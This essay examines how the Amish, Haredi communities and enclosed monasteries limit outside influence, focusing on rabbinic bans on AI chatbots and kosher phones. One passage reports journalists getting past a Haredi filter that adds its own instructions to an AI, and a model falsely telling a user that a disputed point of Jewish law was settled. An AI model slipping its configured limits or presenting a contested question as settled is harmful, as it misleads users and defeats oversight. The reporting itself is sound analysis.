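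The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that high school would expose the children to worldly values at the age when the Amish prepare them for adult life in the church. He found that Wisconsin had not shown that one or two more years of school would benefit them much more than Amish training on farms and in workshops. The state also argued that children who later left the Amish might not have enough schooling to cope. Burger called this speculative because the state had offered no evidence that former Amish became a burden on anyone.

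Burger also said that the religion clauses of the Constitution would not have protected Thoreau, who rejected the values of his time and went to live at Walden Pond, because his reasons were philosophical and personal. Burger stressed that the Amish had not recently discovered a progressive way of raising children, and he relied heavily on their three centuries of history. A secular sanctuary founded next year to protect moral reflection would be much closer to Thoreau's case than to that of the Amish.

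Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father. He wanted the lower courts to hear from the other two, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents for keeping their children home, and had never argued that the parents did so against the children's wishes.

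I think most readers would say Douglas asked the better question, but his remedy of asking the child was weak. A 14-year-old who has known only Amish life, and who will go home with her parents after the hearing, is poorly placed to tell a judge she wants to be an oceanographer. Asking her matters more if she has already seen some of life outside the community, and high school was the main place she might have seen it.

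The Amish also won an exemption from Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme. Many of them regard it as insurance, and they believe the church should look after its own members. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that object to insurance, provided they also gave up the benefits. The Supreme Court refused in 1982 to extend the exemption to the business of Edwin Lee, an Amish employer, but in 1988 Congress extended it to Amish employees of Amish employers. A group must provide for its dependent members and have existed continuously since the end of 1950 to qualify, so new communities are excluded.

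### The New York vaccination case

A vaccination dispute in New York is testing how far *Yoder* extends. From 1966 the state let religious objectors send unvaccinated children to school, but it ended that exemption in 2019 after a severe measles outbreak, keeping only the medical one. State auditors then found unvaccinated pupils at three Amish schools, and the health commissioner fined the schools $118,000. The schools and several Amish men sued and lost, first at trial court level and then on appeal. SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald* records that on 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 2025 ruling for parents who wanted to take their young children out of lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion.

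The appeals court reached the same result again on 30 June 2026. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit accepted that *Yoder* covers more than high school, but only where a law places a burden "of the same character" on parents, meaning real interference with a child's religious development. The judges wrote that a vaccine rule may be a heavy burden, but it does not control what schools teach or make a child affirm any belief. The schools have since asked the Supreme Court to step in a second time, according to Curtis's *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (2026). NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Court turned down a related request from a father in Maine who wanted his son exempted from required vaccines. Justices Alito and Gorsuch noted that they would have sided with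 him.

If the Second Circuit's distinction survives, it is a rough guide to what the Amish could refuse. They might be exempt from a law that put AI tutors in every classroom, because it would closely resemble the compulsory high school attendance in *Yoder*. Requiring a digital identity to enrol a child or see a doctor would be more like the vaccine rule, and the Amish would probably have to comply or go without those services.

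### What still comes in

Outside influence probably reaches the Amish mostly through work. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980), in *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, argued that Amish culture survived largely because families could settle their children on farms. Most families no longer do. Stone and colleagues found that only 37% of the Pennsylvania Dutch speakers aged 15 to 49 in federal surveys from 2000 to 2021 lived on a farm. The rest depend more on trades, shops and factories, where they meet customers and co-workers who are not Amish.

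The loss of farms has done less damage than the 1980 argument would suggest. In the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio, most men were working for wages by the early 2000s, and their children left the church no more often than before. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, however, leaving farming was associated with more departures from the church. Leaving farming also seems to reduce family size. In Holmes County, Old Order farming families averaged 6.88 births and non-farming families 5.90, so the church may gain about one fewer member per family that stops farming, even if every child stays.

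The Amish also hire neighbours to drive them, and a long trip leaves plenty of time to talk. One reader of Amish America describes meeting a college-educated convert off the Greyhound bus in Louisville and driving him to Amish settlements that no bus served. Drivers carry smartphones, so a passenger can ask the driver to look something up or consult a chatbot without breaking any rule about devices.

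Teenagers have more direct access. In the 2014 edition of *Growing Up Amish*, the psychologist Richard Stevick described Amish young people with smartphones and Facebook pages. Many were in Rumspringa, the years between about 16 and baptism when parents and church supervise them less closely. Many Amish therefore see the most of the outside world just before deciding whether to join the church, yet roughly 85% of children still join. This is evidence against the idea that exposure alone breaks up such a community. But a teenager scrolling through Facebook among Amish friends mostly sees other people's lives, whereas a chatbot would answer his own doubts at any hour, for as long as he liked. Nobody has studied how that would affect his decision to join.

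Amish adults have telephones too. In the federal surveys, 56% of Pennsylvania Dutch speakers lived in a household with one, although the sample includes some former Amish and members of related groups.

Political campaigns can reach the Amish without electronics, although most Amish do not vote. In 2004 George W. Bush met a group of them in Lancaster County, and local Republicans worked to register Amish voters. One of the organisers, Chet Beiler, came from an Amish family. Donald Kraybill and the political scientist Kyle Kopko later calculated that about 13% of eligible Amish adults in the settlement had voted, which is low by American standards but a marked rise for Lancaster. In 2016 a group called Amish PAC bought billboards and newspaper advertisements in support of Donald Trump. The Amish read newspapers, which no district had thought to restrict, and an advertisement drafted by a language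 model would have looked the same in print.

The vaccination suit has brought in allies with aims of their own. Amish tradition discourages lawsuits, and Jonas Yoder was in court because Wisconsin had prosecuted him, but in New York the Amish are the ones suing. First Liberty, a religious-liberty law firm, helps represent them. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) led a brief from 21 states on their side, warning that governments would keep encroaching on rights of conscience. The Amish may well agree with all of it, but the case ties three rural schools to a national argument about religion and government that other people started.

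Outside influence is hardest to avoid in health care. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* explains that the Amish have no doctors of their own because they limit schooling. Anyone seriously ill therefore has to trust an outsider. Some of what the Amish hear about medicine also comes from outside. The New York plaintiffs object to vaccines partly because of a connection with aborted fetuses, meaning cell lines that laboratories first grew in the 1960s. This objection cannot have come down from the Anabaptists of the 1690s, so somebody must have told the plaintiffs about the connection, though their lawyers wrote the complaint and may have chosen which reasons to include.

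Outside information has also moved the Amish in the other direction. In 2014 measles spread through settlements in Ohio after unvaccinated Amish men brought it home from relief work in the Philippines. Local health officials worked closely with the community and, Curtis reports, found people surprisingly willing to take the vaccine and to isolate when they fell ill. A rule against all outside medical advice would have excluded those officials' advice too. The Amish seem to have listened to outsiders with good reasons and changed what they did without giving up anything that makes them Amish, which is what one would want from a sanctuary.

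### Whether the Amish will inherit the earth

The economist Robin Hanson, writing mostly on his blog Overcoming Bias, has used growth rates like these to forecast the future of civilisation. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in nearly every rich country. He expects population to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow as well, because fewer people and smaller markets produce fewer new ideas. Meanwhile, he expects insular groups with large families (his usual examples are the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Jews) to keep doubling and eventually replace the mainstream, much as Christians grew from a small sect to take over the Roman Empire.

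Hanson bases the forecast on an idea he calls cultural drift. He argues that societies used to be numerous and separate, so those with harmful customs tended to lose out to their neighbours. Today most of the world shares one broad culture, which changes quickly and has few rivals, so a harmful custom can spread everywhere before anything eliminates it. Hanson thinks low fertility is such a custom. His argument depends on the Amish being insular as well as fertile, because a group that freely copied its neighbours would eventually copy their family size.

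The Amish would need between nine and ten doublings to match the present American population of about 340 million. That would take about 190 years at the Young Center's doubling time and 270 at last year's pace.

Amish birth rates may not be as insulated from the outside world as Hanson's argument requires. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) presents an analysis in which Amish fertility rises and falls with the American rate. The suggested reason is that Amish farms and businesses have to make money like any others, and most Amish accept some spacing of births. If this is right, the outside world can affect couples' decisions about having children without any outside message reaching them. In later figures from Stone and colleagues, fertility among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the late 2000s and then fell, much like the national rate, but fertility among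 German-dialect speakers without telephones was higher in 2020–21 than twenty years before. The strictest Amish may therefore be as insulated as Hanson's argument requires, and the rest only partly insulated.

The history of other high-fertility groups also gives reason to doubt Hanson's forecast. Stone and colleagues compare Amish women with several such groups, and two of these, the French Canadians before 1730 and the Mormons of the mid-19th century, had more children within marriage than the Amish do now. Quebec's birth rate is now below replacement, and Mormon families are far smaller than they were. An observer in 1850 could have made Hanson's forecast about either group. Hanson could fairly answer that neither stayed insular, but his forecast then depends on the Amish remaining insular for two more centuries while their work takes them further into the ordinary economy. Projections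 for the Amish already look a bit high. In 2012, researchers at Ohio State University expected more than a million Amish by around 2050, according to Blackwell's *Amish report staggering growth in Midwest*. At the average pace of growth since 2017, the number in 2050 would be closer to 890,000.

Growing much larger would also change the group's position. Roughly one American in 800 is Amish, so the rest of the country can easily provide them with doctors, roads and police, and excuse them from Social Security and from fighting. If they were a fifth of the population, it would be unclear who would staff the hospitals. The Amish could train doctors and accept more public duties, but this would require the kind of schooling they went to court to avoid.

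Two centuries is also a very long time to assume that AI won't change the economics of population. Hanson concedes that human-level AI might arrive before innovation declines, and if machines can invent, innovation could continue even as the population shrinks.

If he turns out to be right anyway, the groups that inherit the future will be those whose children stay and have many children of their own. On the Ohio figures, those are the groups that let in the least from outside. A community that encouraged its young people to question its beliefs, and lost 40% of them as the New Order does, could still grow if each couple had nearly six children. If each couple had only two, it would shrink to 60% of its size in one generation.

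## Haredi rabbis, the kosher phone and the chatbot

An Amish district usually settles a question about technology by talking until most members agree, whereas Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, leave such questions to their rabbis, who also rule on dress, health and marriage. Israel has about 1.45 million Haredim, 14.3% of its population, according to Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025), and there are large communities in New York and New Jersey. Different Haredi groups follow different rabbis. Each Hasidic group has its own leader, called a rebbe. The "Lithuanian" Haredim look to the heads of their yeshivas, the academies where men study the Talmud, and Sephardi Haredim have their own rabbis.

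### From banning the internet to filtering it

Rabbis tried to control new media long before the telephone. Sapir, a Jewish journal, recounts that in 1529 the rabbis of Salonika forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis. One worry about printing was that people who had their own books would no longer study under a recognised teacher. In January 2000, 29 Haredi rabbis banned the internet.

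That ban did not hold. In May 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a New York baseball stadium, to hear rabbis denounce the internet. In Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who has written a book about technology in Haredi communities, says the original goal was a total ban, but the leaders quickly realised this was impossible and compromised on filtering. Filters vary, and the stricter ones keep out arguments as well as pictures. JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* reports that some block pornography and gambling, while others block a much broader range of material that might lead users away from strict observance.

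RNS's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes how the Rabbinical Committee for Communications worked with Israel's three main mobile companies to create the kosher phone, which makes calls but has no messaging, video, radio or internet. Kosher phones have their own range of numbers, so anyone who receives a call can tell from the number whether the caller is using an approved phone.

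The committee also decides which numbers a kosher phone can reach. It blocked phone-sex lines, but also government welfare agencies, support centres for victims of sexual and domestic violence, and organisations that help people leave the community. The rabbis prefer to deal with violence themselves. With these numbers blocked, a woman whose rabbi sides with her husband would have trouble finding anyone else to ring for help.

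Much of the enforcement works through children, since a parent willing to risk his own reputation for a smartphone may well give it up for his daughter's sake. Parents without an approved number cannot enrol their children in school. In 2015, the schools of the Skver Hasidim in New York had parents accept a similar rule, under which a child could be expelled. Other families also avoid arranging marriages with the children of smartphone users. Men face a direct penalty as well, as anyone who carries an unapproved phone does not count towards the ten men required for public prayer.

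The system also needs help from the state. In 2007 Israel let mobile customers keep their numbers when changing companies, but further agreements exempted kosher numbers. In 2022 a government without Haredi parties moved to end the exemption, which would have let people keep a kosher-looking number on an unrestricted phone. Vandals wrecked several phone shops near Mea She'arim, an ultra-Orthodox neighbourhood of Jerusalem. Shlomo Fischer, a sociologist, told RNS that the outcry had nothing to do with content and that the rabbis feared losing their authority. Shas, a Haredi party, has since taken credit for a law protecting the kosher-phone system, according to The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026).

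Most Haredim in Israel now go online anyway. Cahaner and Malach report that 69% of those aged 20 and over use the internet, up from 42% in 2015 and 28% in 2008. Among other Jews the figure is 94%. Nearly all the growth of the past decade came between 2017 and 2022, and use has hardly risen since. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, put the share higher, at around 80%, perhaps because its question was different. Israel National News reported from the same survey that around half of Haredim had no internet at home, so many must have been going online at work or in public computer rooms.

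Figures on AI are much weaker. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. These numbers come from NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a summary of a Times of Israel report. People who answer an informal survey about technology probably use more of it than their neighbours, so the true share could be a lot lower.

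### The rulings on AI

Skver is based in the village of New Square, New York. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the 16 members of its rabbinical court prohibited AI in every form, "even via phone", in late April 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. Their letter named telephones with text messaging and "even simple phones", according to Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* (2023). About 20 months before OpenAI opened its telephone line, the rabbis had therefore noticed that a kosher phone could still be used to reach AI.

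Other groups followed that spring. *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* (Gold) describes warnings from the leaders of Bobov and both branches of Satmar. Two filtering companies, Meshimer and Geder, told customers they would block every AI-powered website until they found an effective way to filter such sites. In June, 25 well-known Haredi rabbis signed a proclamation banning chatbots.

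A few Orthodox Jews tried to build acceptable chatbots instead. Moishy Goldstein, a Hasid in Brooklyn, told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had sent him news of the Skver ban and suggested a kosher version. Within days he had made Kosher.Chat, which gives answers meant to suit Orthodox Jews. Another chatbot, FrumGPT, worked by text message. When a reporter asked it whether women could be rabbis, it replied that this was "not appropriate", according to The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?* Such a chatbot may keep out heresy but could still shift its users' views, mostly towards what their rabbis already believe.

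The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim's committee on media allowed adults to use AI briefly and critically to look up specific information they needed, according to Israel National News. It warned them not to ask about Jewish law, because AI may invent its sources. Teenagers may not use AI themselves, even with a parent beside them. If a teenager needs something from it, the parent has to ask, check the answer and pass it on. This rule works fairly well if the worry is a child's long private conversations with AI, but it doesn't protect the parent, who talks to the AI instead.

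On 4 January 2026 more than a dozen senior rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, at the request of Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva in South Fallsburg, New York. They agreed on a day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for people who could not manage a full one while working. Schools and yeshivas were to use the day to warn against AI, especially calling or texting it, and to promote phones and phone lines that block it. These details come from Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*, a local report that supports the rabbis.

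The fast seems never to have taken place. The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reports that the rabbis still had no date for it at a second gathering that Thursday. In October, Byron's *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026) still said only that the rabbis had planned one. A few yeshivas could have fasted unreported, but a communal fast across Lakewood and Brooklyn would probably have been reported. Byron adds that the meeting could not bind all Haredim and that some other Haredi groups mocked it.

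The rest of the plan went better. Lakewood Alerts' *5,000+ Bochurim Pack Lakewood High School Gym For Landmark AI Asifa* reports that about 5,000 students filled a high-school gym to hear rabbis speak about AI, and that thousands of women attended another gathering. One reader asked how many of the boys had tried AI for the first time afterwards. By 20 February there was a list of phones with AI blocked, and Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for Haredi teachers, shared it with readers.

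The same month, senior rabbis of Gur, a Hasidic group with followers across Israel, issued a letter calling AI the evil inclination of their generation, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They forbade any "dialogue" with it on any device, even for work. Members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, if the group's technology centre approves them. The article also reports that the ban covers automated customer service that runs on AI, so members may have to hang up if an AI system answers when they call their bank.

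In May the Satmar Rebbe Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of Satmar's two branches (Tikvah, *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?*, 2026), gave an emergency address that was broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. He told followers to stay away from any device that gives access to AI, including kosher phones. According to Israel National News, he also ruled that anyone who knows of another person with a connection to AI must report it to the institution's administration at once, and that whoever keeps silent bears the sin.

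### What the rabbis object to

The Skver rabbis wrote mainly about heresy. They described AI as an unfiltered internet that could bring in unlimited heresy. On this view, the quality of an argument against the faith hardly matters, though a good one may be worse because it is harder to forget. Frieda Vizel, who gives tours of New York's Hasidic neighbourhoods, told Keene that Haredi leaders believe information about religion, faith and sexuality irreversibly corrupts the brain.

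By 2026 the rabbis were talking more about human relationships. One who attended the Lakewood meeting told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will not be able to handle friction with real people, including their husband or wife. The Gur rabbis wrote that many people had found a new and convenient friend in a "non-living entity" and become addicted to talking to it. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a similar worry about prolonged contact. Let's Talk Tech addresses teachers who use AI at the office and cannot see the problem. It argues that occasional use for a defined purpose is use of a tool, whereas a chatbot on a phone is always available and children come to rely on it far more.

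The most distinctive objection is that AI takes the labour out of Torah study. Rashi, an 11th-century commentator, taught that living by the Torah, the body of Jewish scripture and teaching, means labouring at its study, and many Haredi men study well into adulthood. A Haredi leader told Keene that he wanted people preparing a talk for the Sabbath table to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, rather than get the talk from AI at the push of a button. He said the process is part of what is holy. Malkiel Kotler, one of the heads of Lakewood's largest yeshiva, said at the second gathering that Torah learned through AI would not warrant the blessing that Jews say over study.

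This objection would apply even to a chatbot that knew every source and never made a mistake, and it carries over fairly well to moral reflection outside religion. A person who takes a correct moral conclusion from an assistant has not done the thinking, and may not be able to tell when the next conclusion is a bad one. But Haredi toil has limits that would be unacceptable in secular moral reflection, since a student may question a commentator but is not supposed to end up doubting the Torah.

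The last objection, about authority, comes from Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardi rabbi who rules on Jewish law and presents segments about it in the Haredi media. In Spiriton's *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, he argues that even a chatbot that made no mistakes would in effect permit everything, because it would set out every opinion on a question of Jewish law and the user would choose the easiest. Chuta says he would never tell someone about the opposing opinions and let him do what he wants.

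Chuta is right that people often pick the convenient answer. But he also objects to presenting several opinions, which a good adviser would do for someone who meant to think the question through. A sanctuary for moral reflection could easily borrow the rabbis' case for toil, but not this objection, because its members would need to hear the opinions their leaders reject.

Some Orthodox Jews accept chatbots for limited religious uses. In 2025, Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its use of technology, approached the computer scientist Moshe Koppel about a chatbot that would answer from rabbinic literature. NEWSru.co.il reports that the result, Rav Dicta, is mainly for learning and that Koppel says it should not replace a living rabbi. Mordechai Lightstone, Chabad.org's social media editor, thought a chatbot's answer to why good people suffer might prompt reflection. But he found it too general,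 because people usually bring that question to a rabbi when something has happened to them.

### Why keeping devices out no longer works

Television, films and websites all needed a particular machine, so the older defence was to keep that machine out of the house. The Satmar Rebbe said this had been the solution for computers, videos and smartphones, but that AI could be reached from every phone and parents had no way to supervise it.

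Israel National News reports that the Lakewood rabbis were alarmed to discover that people could reach AI services by calling ordinary telephone numbers, as Lewis Wengerd did from an Amish flip phone. Israel's rabbinical committee can block such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent body, which is presumably why the Lakewood rabbis wanted special phone lines. A list of blocked numbers also covers only the services the committee has heard of, and new ones can appear at any time.

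AI also comes built into products that rabbis have already approved. Baruch Kahana of the Technology Awareness Group, an organisation that filters devices for Haredim, has spent ten years making phones kosher in Williamsburg, Brooklyn. A customer who had not sought out a chatbot asked him to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. Kahana said nobody had ever asked him for that before.

A chatbot is difficult to filter even when its location is known. A conventional filter can allow a bank's website and block a newspaper's because the contents of each are fairly predictable. The same chatbot can write an invoice and then an argument for atheism, so a filtering company has to block it completely or find a way to control each conversation. According to NEWSru.co.il, Nechemia Gottlieb, who founded the Technology Awareness Group, admits that effective control is not yet possible. He sees the difficulty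 as a spiritual test from heaven.

Gur's rule deals with this better than most, at least on paper. Because it prohibits the activity of dialogue, it already covers a telephone line or an assistant that did not exist when the rabbis wrote it. It also distinguishes dialogue, which makes prolonged influence possible, from image generation. But like any rule about a private activity, it depends on members' honesty. The Satmar Rebbe's requirement that people report users looks like a response to that problem, with relatives and classmates providing the supervision that restrictions on the device used to provide.

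Approved devices can fail as well. The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK* (2026) reports that in September 2026, students at the Chevron yeshiva in Jerusalem were trying to download Torah lessons when they discovered that the phones the yeshiva had given them could run almost any app. Each student had left a cheque for 1,500 shekels as security against deliberate tampering. The yeshiva had introduced the phones to compete with "kosher" smartphones that look like approved models but aren't. Several leading rabbis had opposed the new phones before the yeshiva's leadership approved them. The students had apparently been trying to follow the rules, so the failure was in the inspection.

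It is unclear how many Haredim carry a second phone. In August 2026 Yitzchak Amit, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, said at a hearing that a significant percentage of them have one kosher phone for show and a real one in the other pocket. The hearing concerned emergency broadcasts by Haredi radio stations, which the communications minister defended partly by saying that some 10,000 kosher phones do not receive alerts from the Home Front Command, Israel's civil defence body. Shas called Amit's remark arrogant. Suri Roth, a political commentator, replied that Amit was generalising from a joke, and that many Haredim who need WhatsApp have a filtered phone just for that.

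Neither side produced any figures. In 2022, RNS did find people who described the practice. One of them, Shlomit, a mother of eight, said many women were holding on to two phones, and complained that the rabbis would not admit there was violence in the community. If some of those women keep the second phone to ring a helpline, blocking helpline numbers adds to the unfiltered phones that the committee wants to get rid of. The rule then leaves the leaders with a false picture of how people live, as happens with the phones that some Amish hide.

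### Making a living under the filter

Work is the main reason the rabbis keep making concessions. According to Cahaner and Malach, 81% of Haredi women in Israel have jobs, compared with 54% of the men. Many men study full-time instead, and in 2023 yeshivas and kollels, their equivalent for married men, had 169,366 students. State support pays for some of this, but many families live mainly on the wife's wage. The way of life the filters protect therefore depends on women who work in the ordinary economy and increasingly need its tools. Chuta himself has one daughter in graphic design and another in accounting, and both use AI regularly.

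In the United States the pressure comes more from online trade. Keene calls the internet the economic lifeblood of Haredi communities, because selling online gives men anonymity and lets women work from home. Haredi leaders told him that AI would become unavoidable in such businesses, and Vizel had recently seen an advertisement for an AI seminar in a Hasidic newspaper. In a comment on The Yeshiva World's report of the second Lakewood gathering, one reader proposed that the rabbis refuse donations from companies that use AI, to show that they were serious.

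Spiriton spoke to David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative Lithuanian community, who described a recent meeting there. One of the community's main rabbis said they could no longer talk about banning the internet, only about how much access to allow. The chief rabbi of the yeshiva then distinguished between going online to make a living and going online to shop. ערוץ 7's *רב ליטאי* (2026) reports that in August 2026 other leading rabbis were still attacking AI and warning against websites that people do not need for work. In its headline, a Lithuanian rabbi tells people not to buy things over the internet.

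The distinction between work and leisure is sensible, but a filter cannot easily apply it. David said that attempts to restrict AI had made it inefficient for people who use it professionally, and that several of his friends had given up their stricter filters as a result. Those friends are now less protected from the rest of the internet than they were before anyone tried to filter AI. The Gur rabbis forbid dialogue even for work, so they don't have to distinguish between purposes, but some members must choose between the rule and a job. Louis Keene told Byron that a strict rule means nothing when nobody follows it. If he is right, it will be worth checking in a few years whether Gur's members follow theirs.

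### Shomrim's test of a filtered computer

In an investigation published in April 2026, Spiriton reports that Shomrim questioned an AI model on a computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The computer was in a small public room for residents without one at home, and it had the strictest level of Haredi filtering. Such computers once gave access only to email and government websites. The filtering company advertises that it controls conversations on some AI sites by adding its own instructions to the AI.

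The restrictions held at first but failed within minutes. The journalists posed as a yeshiva student who thought he was attracted to men. The model reassured him, warned about the harm conversion therapy can do, explained how to find support groups and encouraged him to think more independently of his community. In a separate conversation about God, it described several theologies, some of which rule out a supreme being.

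Military service is one of the most contentious issues between Haredim and other Israelis. The supposed student wrote that he felt he should enlist, although all his rabbis forbade it. The model answered that Jewish law was perfectly clear, that everyone must fight in a commanded war, and that there were no moral exemptions when the nation was in danger. It then encouraged him to enlist and told him whom to contact.

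That answer is more worrying than the filter's failure. Haredi and religious Zionist rabbis have argued for decades about whether full-time Torah students must serve, and both groups know the passage that the model relied on. An explanation of the dispute would have helped the student think. Instead, the model's answer was that no dispute existed, phrased in the language of the law he had been raised to obey, on a matter over which he could lose his life or his place in his family.

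The journalist's test shows that the filter can fail. One computer with the strictest filter, in a room meant for ordinary residents, gave answers that the filter was supposed to block, which refutes any promise that it couldn't. The test is little evidence of how often this happens to residents, most of whom aren't trying to get past the filter. Spiriton printed selected exchanges and did not report how many attempts failed.

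The prompts also limit what one can conclude about the model's own leanings. Each printed message came from someone who was already drawn away from the rabbis' position and felt alone in this, and language models tend to agree with their users. To separate flattery from a liberal bias, someone would have to write as a secular student who wants to enter a yeshiva and whose mother says it will make her ill, a test Spiriton does not report. If the model supported him just as warmly, it would be agreeing with what its users already wanted. If it tried to dissuade him, the rabbis would have better grounds for complaint than their usual ones.

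### Malki and Rabbi Chuta

Malki is 21 and lives in Ramat Gan, next to Bnei Brak. She grew up in a very insular Hasidic community and left it about a year before she spoke to Spiriton. She had been taught that the outside world was monstrous and contained only heresy, hedonism and drugs. She was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave, because she had grown up thinking of them as monsters too. She wrote down her thoughts and showed them to nobody.

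She started using AI just as her parents decided to marry her off quickly. She'd had internet access before, but AI was different. She first asked about daily life, then about deeper matters, such as the psychological effects of having a large family or of never touching anyone of the opposite sex. She asked about jobs, what tragedy was, whether she was allowed to be angry with her parents, and how to tell them she was leaving. She says AI let her think without restriction, after a childhood in which every question had one answer.

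Chuta tells of a man at his yeshiva who said his wife had not spoken to him for four months. Chuta asked how that was possible, since one side normally gives in after a day or two. The man replied he had looked into it and found that she was having heart-to-heart conversations with an AI and no longer needed him. Chuta believes that AI does more damage among Haredim than among other people, because everything in their society is based on the Torah's perspective and outside perspectives pull it apart.

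The wife's account is missing. The chatbot may have replaced her husband, or she may have stopped speaking to him for some other reason and found the chatbot afterwards. Still, the mechanism Chuta fears is plausible. A quarrel that used to end because both people were lonely by the second day might now go on for months. Rahman and colleagues' experiment also gives some support to his broader suspicion that AI makes people go easy on themselves, though the effect was short-lived.

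Without the conversations themselves, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot manipulated Malki or freed her. Her certainty is weak evidence, since the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not sense which persuaders were giving them inaccurate claims. Her story also comes from an article about how AI is opening up Haredi society, and a journalist writing on that subject had no particular reason to look for a woman who asked the same questions and decided to stay. Two of the questions she mentions are about the psychological effects of Haredi customs, and a chatbot that answered only with harms would have been steering her, even if every harm was real.

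Most of the other evidence favours "freed". She was writing down her doubts before she had anyone to discuss them with. She could also check much of what she learned. She had believed there were no normal people outside, and after a year living among outsiders she can judge that for herself. The influence she escaped was much stronger than anything in the experiments on AI persuasion, because she had been given one answer to each question, had no outsider to ask and was soon to be married.

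It would have been better if Malki had depended less on one adviser. David and Shomron (2025), in *Utilizing information communication technologies (ICTs) during the process of disaffiliating*, compare leaving the ultra-Orthodox world to migration, because the person has to learn a new culture with its own norms. Migrants usually learn the new culture from many people who contradict one another, but Malki learned much of it from a chatbot, including what kinds of love there are. If the chatbot had given her a slanted picture, she would have had few ways to notice before she left.

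Boys who leave the community have more schooling to make up than girls. Only 16% of Haredi boys in Israel take any of the school-leaving exams, compared with 77% of girls, according to Cahaner and Malach. Spiriton suggests that AI could fill some of the gaps in languages and mathematics, subjects that the leadership tries to keep from students so that they stay. A chatbot that taught a boy algebra would make it easier for him to leave, even if it never mentioned God.

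The duty to report AI users would make Malki's position worse, which the Satmar Rebbe probably did not intend. A young woman in his community who has begun to doubt might otherwise first talk to a sister or a friend, who might give her a good reason to stay. But if she mentions that some of her questions came from a conversation with a chatbot, the sister has to report her or carry the sin herself. The chatbot won't report her to the school, so she has a reason to take her next question there too.

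## Monasteries: withdrawal for the sake of contemplation

Catholic monks and nuns ask to join as adults and have years to reconsider, whereas Amish and Haredi children grow up under rules their parents chose. Malki, for example, had to work out what she thought while her family was trying to marry her off. Monasteries also restrict outside influence for a different purpose. Amish churches limit technology to hold a community together, while an enclosed monastery exists for contemplation, meaning sustained attention to God through prayer, silence and slow reading. Of the communities that already exist, the enclosed monastery is probably the closest to a sanctuary for moral reflection.

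A monastery isn't a sanctuary for thinking about morality from scratch. A contemplative nun has already decided that God exists and that the Church teaches the truth about him, and she wants quiet so that she can live by those beliefs. Any thinking she does about right and wrong starts from them.

### Joining and leaving

Benedict of Nursia, a sixth-century Italian abbot, wrote the rule that Benedictine and Cistercian monasteries still follow. In *The Rule of Saint Benedict* (1981), an English edition, he tells monks not to make entry easy for newcomers. A man must keep knocking for four or five days and endure harsh treatment before the monks let him into the guest quarters. He then spends a year as a novice, hears the entire Rule read three times, and may leave whenever he likes. At the end of the year he promises to obey, to live as a monk and to stay in that community for good. Under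 the Rule, he is then no longer free to leave, but the monastery keeps the clothes he arrived in so that he can have them back if he leaves anyway.

Contemplative nuns now have a far longer trial. Under *Cor Orans* (2018), the Vatican's rules for women's monasteries, a woman trains for nine to twelve years before she takes solemn vows, which are permanent. She spends most of those years inside the monastery, among women who have already committed to the life, while her career and outside friendships lapse, so by the ninth year she knows monastic life well but knows less about the alternative.

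Benedict let parents give a young son to the monastery by wrapping his hand in the altar cloth together with a written promise. They had to swear never to give him any property, so that the hope of it would not tempt him to leave. The Church has since abandoned the practice, and novices must now be at least 17.

A nun in temporary vows may leave when they expire, but one in solemn vows needs the Holy See, the Church's central government in Rome, to release her. No modern court would stop her from walking out, but she could struggle to support herself because she gave up her property when she took her vows. Under canon law she can claim nothing for her work, although the community is supposed to treat her fairly and charitably. A nun who begins to doubt at 50, after 25 years in a monastery, therefore has a strong reason not to pursue the thought.

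### The porter, the letter and the journey

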